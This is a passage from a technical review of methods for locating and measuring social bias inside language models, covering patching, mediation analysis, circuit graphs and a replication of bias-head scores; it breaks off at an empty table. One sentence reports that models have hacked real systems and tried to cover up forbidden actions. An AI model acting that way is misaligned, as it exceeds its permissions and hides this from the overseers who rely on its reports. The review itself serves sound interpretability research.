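The six concepts were also topics in reviews, such as food and acting, rather than social groups, and the question was whether the model linked them to positive or negative sentiment. For gender and occupations, BiasLens had correlations of 0.42 to 0.79 with a measure that also compares vectors inside the model, but only 0.15 to 0.49 with a measure based on the probabilities of generated text. The second comparison matters more for an audit of what a model writes.

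Gao and colleagues also applied BiasLens to medicine. In Gemma 2 2B, the score for surgery was 0.113 when they compared public with private insurance. They write that the model aligns surgery more with insured patients, but the score can't support this, because both groups have insurance and the score doesn't show which group the model associates more with surgery.

Even a real association may not affect a decision. Karvonen and Marks note that after their edit, a model can still associate nurses with a gender, but gender no longer influences whom it would interview. An auditor can use BiasLens to choose pairs of concepts to investigate, but then has to test the model's decisions.

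### From one decision to free text

A summary or letter can be biased without containing a biased decision. In *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), three language models wrote persuasive messages for different audiences. Messages for men and younger people tended to be more assertive and less hedged, while those for women and older people tended to be warmer and softer. Giving the models more context widened the differences. The study measured wording, not how well the messages persuaded people.

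A model can also be biased in what it leaves out. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made male and female versions of the care records of 617 older people in London. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. Llama 3 showed no significant differences, but Gemma described men's needs more directly. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Gemma used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men.

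Rickman found only 18 invented medical terms in the four models' summaries, so the differences came mainly from omissions. In total, Gemma used 15,065 words about physical health for men and 14,391 for women. That is about one extra word for every five or six pairs of summaries, which is too small a difference to notice by reading a few of them.

An attribution map starts from words in the output, so it can't explain why a summary omits a diagnosis. The auditor can supply the missing words, for example by measuring the log-probability of the sentence about delirium from the man's summary after each version of the record. Gemma also began women's summaries more often with a phrase such as "The text describes", which may make a vague description more likely later. Scoring the delirium sentence after both openings would show how much of the difference the opening explains.

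An auditor looking for such differences needs a way to compare whole texts, and the tool used to compare them may itself be biased. Rickman rejected one sentiment classifier because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records. Scores from the two classifiers that passed this check had a correlation of only 0.09, although both rated Gemma's summaries as more negative for men. Counts of particular words were easier to interpret.

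Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, compare the claims in the texts. Their method, FiSCo, takes two responses, splits each into separate claims and checks whether the other response supports each claim. If the responses contain ten claims each and 12 of the 20 are supported, their similarity is 0.6. A statistical test then checks whether responses for different groups are less similar than responses for the same group, which separates the effect of the group from the ordinary variation between a model's answers. In their experiments, FiSCo detected subtle bias more reliably than existing measures.

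Xu and colleagues use Welch's t-test, which probably makes their results look more certain than they are. Ten responses per group produce 100 pairs between the groups and 90 within them, and the test treats these as 190 independent measurements even though they come from only 20 responses. Shuffling the group labels many times and repeating the comparison each time would avoid this problem. FiSCo can also miss differences in tone, since two letters can make the same claims with different warmth.

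When bias is a matter of tone, its effect on each word may be tiny. Suppose replacing "Emily" with "Greg" lowers the log-probability of each of a letter's 200 tokens by 0.02. Each token becomes only 2 percent less likely, so a saliency map for any one of them would show almost nothing, but the whole letter becomes about 55 times less likely. A score for the whole span can detect this total effect. Finding out whether Greg's letter would be cooler in tone or merely different requires generating new letters.

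## Following a bias through the layers

In multi-layer bias propagation, early layers encode a group cue, and later layers copy, amplify or suppress it, or combine it with other information. A model's letter can therefore depend on an applicant's gender even if no single layer links "Emily" directly to warmer words. An early layer might add information about gender to the residual stream at the name. An attention head might copy that information to the last token of the prompt, where a later layer combines it with "nurse" and raises the logit for "caring". Another layer might lower that logit again.

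An input token's score reflects only the net effect of all these steps. To find out which layers were involved, an analyst has to intervene inside the network.

### Why an input score cannot show the route

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so a layer $F_\ell$ turns the stream $h_{\ell-1}$ into $h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$. Let $J_\ell$ be the matrix of derivatives of $F_\ell$. A small change $v$ in the stream then becomes $v + J_\ell v$, or $(I + J_\ell)v$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the derivative across $L$ layers is the product

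$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_0} = (I + J_L)\cdots(I + J_2)(I + J_1)$$

For two layers, multiplying out the brackets gives

$$I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1$$

Each term is one path the change can take. It can skip both layers, pass through only layer 1, only layer 2, or both. The number of paths doubles with every layer, so the smallest GPT-2, with 12 attention layers and 12 feed-forward layers, has about 16.8 million paths, without counting separate heads or tokens. The gradient at the input is the sum over all of them.

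Suppose each layer works on a single number, with $J_1 = 1$ and $J_2 = -0.9$. Layer 1 doubles the signal from the group cue, and layer 2 removes most of it. The four paths contribute 1, 1, −0.9 and −0.9, which add up to 0.2, so the cue looks faint on a saliency map. But if the analyst removes layer 2's contribution, only the first two paths remain, and the effect of the cue rises to 2.

The score of 0.2 is correct as a measure of the cue's effect on the output. It just fits many different networks:

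| $J_1$ | $J_2$ | Effect of the cue | Effect without layer 2 | Sensitivity after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

No calculation that starts from 0.2 can recover the row. Integrated Gradients doesn't help, because it is implementation invariant and so gives all three networks the same scores. AttnLRP isn't implementation invariant and might give them different scores, but the differences wouldn't necessarily reflect the route.

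A bias that mostly cancels out still matters to an auditor, because the cancellation may depend on the prompt. If a different prompt weakens layer 2 from −0.9 to −0.4, the effect of the cue rises from 0.2 to 1.2. Something like this could explain why a company's description brought out a bias in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests that short prompts had not shown, although they didn't test this explanation.

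The result of a concept test also depends on the layer tested. In the first network, moving the activation after layer 1 changes the output at a rate of $1 + J_2 = 0.1$, while moving it after layer 2 changes the output at a rate of 1, so a test at the later layer makes the model look ten times as sensitive to the concept. With $J_2 = -1.1$, the rate after layer 1 would be −0.1 and the two tests would give opposite signs, as sometimes happens with concept vectors in image networks.

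Both rates are correct, but each measures the effect per unit of movement in the activation. The cue moves the activation by 2 after layer 1 and by 0.2 after layer 2, and multiplying each distance by its rate gives 0.2 at both layers. An auditor who reports a concept's sensitivity should therefore also report how far the group cue moves the activation at that layer.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

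Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, traced gender bias through GPT-2 using mediation analysis, a method from causal inference. In the standard example, a drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them affects the disease too. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through aspirin, the mediator. In a language model, the mediator can be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer.

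The models had to continue prompts such as "The nurse said that". The measure of bias, $y$, is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype ("he") divided by the probability of the stereotypical one ("she"). The intervention replaces "nurse" with "man". Let $x_0$ be the original prompt and $x_1$ the changed one, and let $z_0$ and $z_1$ be the values that the mediator takes in those two runs. The three effects for one prompt are

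$$\text{total} = \frac{y(x_1, z_1)}{y(x_0, z_0)} - 1$$

$$\text{direct} = \frac{y(x_1, z_0)}{y(x_0, z_0)} - 1$$

$$\text{indirect} = \frac{y(x_0, z_1)}{y(x_0, z_0)} - 1$$

To measure the direct effect, an analyst changes "nurse" to "man" in the prompt but holds the mediator at its value for "nurse". To measure the indirect effect, the analyst keeps "nurse" in the prompt and sets only the mediator to its value for "man". The analyst can run the same prompt as often as needed, whereas in medicine nobody can give the same patient both treatments.

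Separating the direct and indirect effects can reveal suppression that isn't visible in the total effect. In the two-layer example, if layer 2's contribution is the mediator and effects are measured as differences instead of ratios, the cue has a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of −1.8, which add up to the 0.2 on the saliency map. In a non-linear network, the two effects don't have to add up to the total, although they approximately did for GPT-2's attention heads.

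For "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1, so the total effect was 92.6. This number reflects both bias and ordinary grammar. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" would still have a total effect of 12.1 if it used "he" correctly after "man". A component with a large indirect effect may therefore carry information about gender in general, which the model also needs to use pronouns correctly.

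The averages also need careful interpretation, because a few occupations can dominate them. The ratio can become huge when "he" starts out very unlikely. Over 2,873 prompts, the total effect in GPT2-small averaged 112, but it was 129 for occupations that people associate with women and 15 for those they associate with men.

Vig and colleagues tested attention heads on longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". In the stereotypical continuation, "was caring", "she" is the nurse. In the alternative, "was screaming", "she" is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and copied the resulting attention weights into the original run, one head at a time. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of all 144 in GPT2-small.

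This is weaker evidence than it seems that only a few heads matter, because many of the others reduced the effect. Suppose some heads raise the bias by a total of 15 and others lower it by 5, for an overall effect of 10. A few strong heads can match that effect while, among the remaining heads, some raise the bias by 5 and others lower it by 5. An auditor who switched off only the strong heads would leave both of those groups in place.

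They also compared the effects of changing single neurons with the effect of changing all neurons together. In GPT2-small, the single effects added up to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. They concluded that neurons amplify each other's effects. Measuring effects with a ratio may account for much of this gap, though. If two independent changes each triple $y$, each has an effect of 2, but together they multiply $y$ by nine, an effect of 8. Similarly, thousands of tiny independent effects that add up to 4.0 would have a joint effect of about 54. For the smallest model, whose single effects added up to 6.8, this calculation gives about 900, but the measured joint effect was 130.9.

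The calculation is rough, because the published figures are averages over prompts and neurons in neighbouring layers partly carry the same information. Vig and colleagues report that their results hold with other measures of bias. Still, the comparison of 4.0 with 112.3 can't by itself show that the neurons interact. For attention heads, where all the effects were small and multiplying them gives nearly the same result as adding them, the sum was within about 11 percent of the joint effect.

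They ran the same tests on a GPT-2 with random weights as a useful check. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers used standard statistics and found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternative explanations.

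On the occupation prompts, the random network had a total effect of 0.12, compared with 112 for the trained one. On Winogender, one of the two sets of longer sentences, the effects were much closer, at 0.05 for the random network and 0.10 for the trained one. The random network's effect was probably this large because Vig and colleagues left out sentences with a negative total effect, along with the weakest quarter of the rest, which would give even a random network a positive average. Without this filter, the trained GPT2-small's effect on Winogender was 0.02.

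### Activation patching

The indirect effect is an early form of activation patching in language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the analyst runs the model on two matched inputs, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures the change in the output. For a bias audit, the two inputs could be the same prompt with the name Emily in one and Greg in the other, and the output could be the difference between the logits for "caring" and "skilled".

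Patching has an advantage over removing a component or setting it to zero, because the model produced the copied value on a realistic input. But the two prompts have to line up token by token. If "Emily" is one token and the other name is two, every activation after the name is shifted by one position. Vig and colleagues used only occupations that GPT-2's tokenizer encodes as a single token.

The direction of the copy can change the conclusion. Suppose two attention heads each encode the applicant's gender as 1 for Emily and 0 for Greg, and the output is the larger of the two values. Copying one head's value from Greg's run into Emily's leaves the output at 1, because the other head still supplies a 1. Copying it from Emily's run into Greg's raises the output from 0 to 1. An analyst who copies only from Greg's run into Emily's, one head at a time, could conclude that neither head matters.

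Path patching narrows the test to a connection between components. As *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, it intervenes on one path and leaves the rest of the network untouched. In the two-layer example, the analyst can pass layer 1's response to the cue on to layer 2 while keeping everything else at its value without the cue. The output then changes by −0.9, which is the contribution of the path through both layers. Because there are many paths, analysts need a reason to suspect a particular one.

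### When a later layer compensates

Removing a component can have a small effect even when the component contributed a lot. In the two-layer example, layer 1 adds 1 to the residual stream. Removing that contribution would lower the output from 0.2 to −0.8 if layer 2's contribution stayed the same, but the output falls only to 0.1. Layer 2 subtracts 0.9 times everything in the stream, so without layer 1 its contribution changes from −1.8 to −0.9, which makes up for nine tenths of the loss.

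An analyst can measure the compensation by removing layer 1 twice, once with layer 2 free to respond and once with layer 2's contribution held at its original −1.8. The output falls by 0.1 in the first case and by the full 1 in the second, so layer 2 restored 0.9 when it was free to respond.

Both results are useful, but for different purposes. If a developer plans to delete layer 1's contribution to make the model fairer, the fall of 0.1 is the relevant result, because layer 2 will also respond to the deletion in the finished product. The contribution of 1 is more relevant to an auditor who wants to know where the model added information about gender.

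A backup head can also compensate. Suppose a second head copies the applicant's gender to the last token only when the first has not done so. In normal use, the second head contributes nothing, and patching it has no effect. When the analyst removes the first head, the second takes over, and the output again stays the same. The analyst has to remove both to see the dependence. With 144 heads there are 10,296 pairs to try, and a third head could back up the second.

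### Estimating patches from gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Patching each of GPT-3's 9,216 attention heads at each token of a 100-token prompt would take 921,600 runs. Testing connections between heads would take even more runs, because about 42 million pairs of heads lie in different layers.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from the gradient. Let $a$ be a component's activation in the first run, $a + \delta$ its activation in the second, and $M$ the output score. The true effect of the patch and the estimate are

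$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for every component. According to *RelP* (2025), the whole procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Edge attribution patching applies the same method to connections between components, using the change in the earlier component and the gradient at the later one.

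The estimate resembles gradient times input, but multiplies the gradient by the difference between two real runs instead of by the input. It therefore has the same weakness where the output is flat. A version based on Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) recommends this version when the gradient at a single point underestimates an important connection. *RelP* keeps the single backward pass but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation.

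Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied where the error comes from. By a Taylor expansion, it is

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \text{smaller terms}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score with respect to the patched activation. They found that the error depends mainly on how later layers respond to the patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750 percent, which was worse than leaving it uncorrected.

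Their remedy computes the curvature term for the whole network, which makes the cost about three times that of a single backward pass. To save computation, they correct only the components with a high reliability score, a name that is easy to misread because a high value means an unreliable estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

The curvature correction can be too small when a patch is large. Suppose the output is the smooth function log(1 + *eᶻ*) and a patch moves *z* from −5 to 5, which raises the output by 5.00. The gradient at −5 is tiny, so attribution patching estimates a rise of only 0.07. The reliability score is about 5, which correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable, but adding the curvature term raises the estimate only to 0.40. Zhang and Wang therefore also split large patches into smaller steps and correct the estimate for each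 one. With five steps, the estimate is 4.99.

On Llama 3.1 8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82 percent, whereas Integrated Gradients would take an estimated 25 days of GPU time per task on a model of this size. The error was measured against activation patching, so the correction brings the estimates closer to activation patching results. It does not correct for compensation. In the two-layer example, where everything is linear and the estimate is exact, the estimate and activation patching both give layer 1 an effect of 0.1.

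Researchers often use these estimates to find a circuit, a small set of components that produces a behaviour. *Failure by Interference* tests a circuit by replacing the activations of everything outside it with those from a different prompt and checking how much of the correct token's logit remains. In preliminary trials on balancing parentheses, edge attribution patching found no circuits that did reasonably well on this test, so the paper used activation patching instead. To reduce computation, it searched only the attention heads and left all the feed-forward layers in the circuit. An auditor can screen thousands of components with gradients, but should patch the ones that go in the report.

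### Circuit graphs

Heads and layers take part in many unrelated computations, so we can find that a head carries bias without learning what it computes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, presents a method for breaking the computation into smaller parts that people can often name. The method produces a circuit graph, whose nodes are features inside the network and whose edges are their effects on one another. The paper calls this an attribution graph, but it is different from the token influence graph that CAGE builds.

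They begin by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a long list of features, of which only a few are active for any token. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The imitation of the output at layer $\ell$ is

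$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the features at layer $\ell'$ and $W^{\ell'\to\ell}$ holds what they add at layer $\ell$. Training minimises the difference between $\hat y^{\ell}$ and the real output, with a penalty for each active feature.

Replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original in half of the test cases. The test cases were all tokens that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence.

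A replacement that is wrong half the time would be a poor basis for explaining a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust it to each prompt. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one, and they freeze the attention weights and the divisors used for normalisation at their values from the original run. The adjusted model then reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt, and the effects between features become linear. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

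$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the first feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is a sum over all the linear paths between the two, through attention heads and the residual stream.

This is the path expansion again, except that a path through several features is split into several edges, so the analyst can see where a signal grows or shrinks. In the example used to explain the method, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features for a first letter in the right position, then to a feature for the output "DAG".

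The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. A pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20 percent less of the behaviour, but it still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Pruning could easily remove the parts of the graph that show a weak bias.

Freezing the attention weights leaves a larger gap, as it does in LRP: the graph shows what information a head moved but not why. In the acronym example, "National" has very little influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by directing attention. A group cue could work the same way. If a woman's name makes the model attend to the gaps in a résumé and a man's name makes it attend to the promotions, the graph for the woman will show the gaps as the reason for a rejection and may not connect them to the name. Vig and colleagues tested this kind of effect in their experiments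 with heads by changing only where the heads attended.

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to show which features interact to produce attention weights.

Error terms are another gap. They have no incoming edges, so the part of a bias that passes through one can't be traced back any further. Even without errors, the replacement model can reach the right output through different steps than the original model. Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by changing the strength of a feature in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph. The two usually agreed qualitatively, with some deviations.

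The two-layer example shows how a graph could misrepresent a suppressed bias. Layer 1 adds 1 in response to the cue, and layer 2 subtracts 1.8. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both layers with a single feature that contributes 1 at layer 1 and −1.8 at layer 2. Edges in the graph combine a feature's contributions at all layers, so this feature gets one edge of −0.8 to the output, next to the cue's direct edge of 1. The total of 0.2 is correct. Going by the graph, however, removing the feature would raise the effect to 1, whereas removing layer 2 from the real network raises it to 2. Using a separate transcoder for each layer would avoid this merging, though Ameisen and colleagues found the cross-layer version easier to interpret overall.

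The most demanding step is training the transcoder, which had up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Each graph explains one predicted token on one prompt. Explaining every token of two 200-token letters, one for Emily and one for Greg, would take 400 graphs, which someone would have to read. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that makes graphs for popular open models, so auditors outside the company can at least try the method.

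### After Anthropic's change of priorities

Circuit graphs came out of a long-term effort to explain a network's mechanisms completely. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from that goal. The team now favours work that is likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

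The reasons are mostly practical. Models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including hacking real systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. They also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. The announcement concerns research priorities and doesn't show that the published graphs are wrong. For an auditor, it means Anthropic is less likely to spend years filling the gaps in them.

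Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them.

Some newer tools turn activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer them from the conversation, so an auditor can much more easily notice that the model represents a group cue nobody thought to test. However, training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. Even a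 faithful description, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model used the cue, so the auditor still has to patch the activation or swap the cue to find out.

The Jacobian lens reads concepts from the middle layers by averaging derivatives over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor readings. Derivatives through later layers are products of the same $(I + J)$ terms, so the lens could also give a weak reading for a concept that those layers usually suppress.

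Some researchers are still pursuing detailed mechanisms. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. In InceptionV1, an older image network, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the general claim a working hypothesis and extends it to language models with trillions of parameters. If it holds, analysts could build circuit graphs from a model's own neurons, and would no longer need to train a transcoder or worry about whether it computes its output differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues also mention the option of using a model's own neurons.

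## Where studies locate bias in the layers, and whether the locations hold up

If researchers knew which layers produce a social bias, developers could edit a few components instead of retraining the whole model, and auditors would know where to test. The reported locations in seven studies from 2025 and 2026 range from the first layers to the last.

Two of the studies changed activations directly. In *BIASEDIT*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) added noise to the words that name a social group, then restored one activation at a time and measured how much of the gap between the probabilities of a stereotyped sentence and its opposite came back. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied wording that women use more often than men, such as "maybe" and "we". When requests used this wording, models wrote simpler, less formal emails and job applications. To find the layers involved,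 the researchers copied activations from one version of a request into the other.

Two more studies used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection between components. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) looked at gender and occupation, and at nationality with prompts such as "Afghan people are so". *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) compared sentences about "we" with sentences about "they".

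The remaining three studies scored individual neurons. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, had models fill in a blank with one of two group words and used a form of Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the choice. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, divided each neuron's activation for a stereotyped word by its activations for an opposite word and an unrelated one. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, looked for neurons whose activations change when only the group word in a prompt changes.

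Most of the papers cover several models. The table gives one from each, with layers numbered from 0.

| Study | Model | Kind of bias | Method | Where the bias appeared | Effect of an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT2-medium, 24 layers | Gender and race stereotypes | Noise, then restoring activations | Feed-forward parts of layers 0–5 (gender) and 0–10 (race) | Edits to the last three layers reduced bias |
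| Van Koevering and Field | Llama 3.2 3B, 28 layers | Response to wording associated with women | Activation patching | Strongest in layers 0–7, but fairly even | Steering at layer 5 changed the style, but easily made text incoherent |
| Chandna and colleagues | Llama-2, 32 layers | Nationality and gender | Edge attribution patching | Layers 0–11 and 30–31 | Bias fell by 9 to 35 percent |
| Prama and colleagues | Llama-2, 32 layers | "We" against "they" | Edge attribution patching | Layers 16–23 | Bias fell by 26 percent (6 percent for random edges) |
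| Gamboa and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers | Seven kinds, in four languages | Integrated Gradients on neurons | Mostly the last two layers | Bias fell by 85 percent, accuracy by 10 points |
| D'Souza | GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | Four kinds of stereotype | Ratios of activations | No single stage | Almost none |
| Martra and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | Five kinds | Differences between paired prompts | Up to 40 feed-forward neurons | Bias moved in both directions |

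### One model, different prompts

The two studies of edges are the most useful to compare, because both include Llama-2 and use the same method, yet the layers they identify don't overlap. A difference in model can't explain this, but the studies also differ in the kind of bias, the prompts and the output score. Chandna and colleagues added up the probabilities of positive next words, while Prama and colleagues also subtracted those of negative ones. For the comparison prompts, one study replaced the nationality with "Emirati", and the other replaced the identity with "abc".

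The layers that Chandna and colleagues report are only approximate. According to the paper, each of them has more than 20 percent of the important edges. That can't be true of all 14 layers, even if every edge counts towards both of the layers it connects.

A small change in wording can change which edges are important. Chandna and colleagues found little overlap between the important edges for "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so", although both prompts test the same bias. For gender, they found substantial overlap between the edges for a sentence about a doctor's mistake and one about a doctor's miracle. These sentences have opposite meanings but the same structure, so the edges may reflect a sentence's form more than its bias.

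Further training can also change which edges matter. Chandna and colleagues trained their models on Shakespeare, which left the bias unchanged but noticeably changed the important edges. When Prama and colleagues did the same, GPT-2 Small kept 92 percent of its top 300 edges for positive statements about "we", but Llama-2 kept only 2 percent. Llama-2 has more than 540,000 candidate edges, so small changes to many similar scores could reshuffle the top 300 without changing the computation much. Still, a list of important edges from one version of a model can't be relied on for the next version.

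Differences between models probably explain less of the disagreement. Prama and colleagues found the important edges mostly in the middle and late layers of all four of their models, and Gamboa and colleagues report that many of their observations about Llama also apply to Gemma and Olmo. But the model matters to some extent. Chandna and colleagues located bias in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 Small, and mainly in layers 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 of the 36 layers in GPT-2 Large.

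### Depths that follow from the method

Some methods tend to find effects at a particular depth. Xu and colleagues added noise at the group word, and restoring the feed-forward activations there had the largest effect in early layers. This is expected, because later layers can copy the restored information to other tokens. At the token just before the stereotyped word, the effects were strongest in the upper layers. A claim about the depth of a bias is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the token.

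Van Koevering and Field measured how far each patch shifted the next-token probabilities. The shift was 6.4 to 6.6 in layers 0 to 7 and still 5.4 in layer 22. If a patch replaces the activations of every token, the later layers receive only the other prompt's activations, so the output should shift by the same amount at any depth. The measured shifts are close to that pattern and give little evidence of where the bias is located. The measure also counts any change in the next token, whether or not it makes the text simpler or less formal.

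Gamboa and colleagues used the difference in probability between two answers, such as "Women" and "Men", as the output score. Neurons in the last layers affect those words almost directly, so a neuron that promotes "Women" in any context could get a high score. Disability was an exception, with more of its neurons in early layers.

D'Souza's ratios also have a weakness, because a neuron that is almost inactive on a comparison word can produce a huge ratio. This probably explains the largest one, 707,766. An activation of 0.7 divided by 0.000001 gives 700,000, even if 0.7 is an ordinary value for that neuron. Ranking neurons by these ratios may therefore mostly select those with tiny denominators. That makes the presence of at least eight of the top 200 feed-forward activations in every layer weak evidence that stereotypes have no particular location.

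Differences in prompts, output scores and methods seem to explain more of the disagreement than differences between models do. The studies can't separate these causes further because nobody has run all the methods on the same model with the same prompts.

### What the interventions confirm

Prama and colleagues compared patching the 1 percent of edges their method ranked highest with patching random edges. In GPT-2 Small, bias fell by 3 percent with the top edges and 2 percent with random ones. In Llama-3 8B, it fell by 36 percent and 10 percent. Their method therefore finds edges that matter more than most. But the patches also badly damaged the models' performance on tests of grammar, common sense and word prediction, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the reduction in bias may come from this damage.

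Their results also suggest that the bias is less concentrated than the attribution scores. In Llama-2, the top 1 percent of edges had more than 70 percent of the total score, but patching them reduced the bias by only 26 percent. Across the four models, the top 30 edges alone reproduced 14 to 39 percent of the bias, assuming the reduced networks were less biased than the full ones.

Prama and colleagues conclude that bias is entangled with general language ability, while Martra and colleagues conclude that the two can be separated. The size of the intervention may explain the difference. Martra and colleagues set at most 40 neurons in Llama 3.2 1B to zero, less than 0.031 percent of its feed-forward neurons, and the model kept 99.49 percent of its performance on reasoning and general knowledge. Removing so few neurons might do little damage regardless of which ones are chosen. The score Martra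 and colleagues used to select neurons does not distinguish those that promote a stereotype from those that counteract it, which is why removing the selected neurons sometimes increased the bias.

An edit can also work in layers far from where tracing found the bias. Xu and colleagues traced bias to early layers of GPT2-medium, but got their best results by editing the last three. The model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in 66 percent of gender pairs before the edit and 49 percent after it, where 50 is neutral. Editing the first layers harmed language modelling more, especially in Mistral and Llama 3. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the bias arises in the edited layers. The hiring edit couldn't show where its bias arose either, because it changed every layer.

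D'Souza trained a probe on GPT-2 Small to tell stereotyped sentences from their opposites, and it was 73 percent accurate. Removing about 5 percent of the neurons from the probe's input lowered its accuracy to chance. But removing the highest-ranked neurons from the model itself only reduced how often the model preferred stereotyped sentences from 55.97 to 55.85 percent. A probe that used only the word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, was also 73 percent accurate. Both probes may just have detected words such as "dirty" and "clean".

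### An audit of bias heads

DiffHeads (Han et al., 2026) selects and removes attention heads that are supposed to cause bias. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) rebuilt the method on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to find out what its scores measure.

The models take on a persona and answer questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. A response is unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines or hedges. The score of attention head $h$ for a response is

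$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\max(0,\; c_{r,h}\cdot \bar v)^2$$

where $R$ is the set of response tokens, $c_{r,h}$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at token $r$, and $\bar v$ is a reference direction computed from the response. The method averages these scores separately over unfair and fair responses. It then removes the heads that rank near the top for unfair responses but not for fair ones. The original description doesn't say how many top heads to use. Alam used the top 20, which left ten heads to remove in each model.

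Alam confirmed the behaviour the method is meant to explain. Qwen picked a group in 80 percent of its direct answers but in only 23 percent of the answers it reasoned through step by step.

The scores at first seemed to measure response length. Alam made one head map of the differences between unfair and fair responses and another of the differences between long and short ones. The two maps had a correlation of −0.950 on Qwen and −0.768 on Llama. This was plausible because picking a group takes fewer words than declining to. Further checks, including weaker personas and a fixed window of 12 tokens, also suggested that the scores measured length.

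None of these checks could separate length from fairness. If every unfair response is short and every fair one is long, sorting by fairness and sorting by length produce the same two groups, so the two maps are mirror images whatever the heads respond to.

Alam therefore ran an experiment with the same 60 questions, the same ten selected heads and four prompts. Two of the prompts were the original ones. Of the two new ones, one asked for a detailed explanation, to produce long unfair answers, and the other asked for one short sentence, to produce short fair answers.

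| Prompt | Correlation of head score with length | Correlation of head score with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
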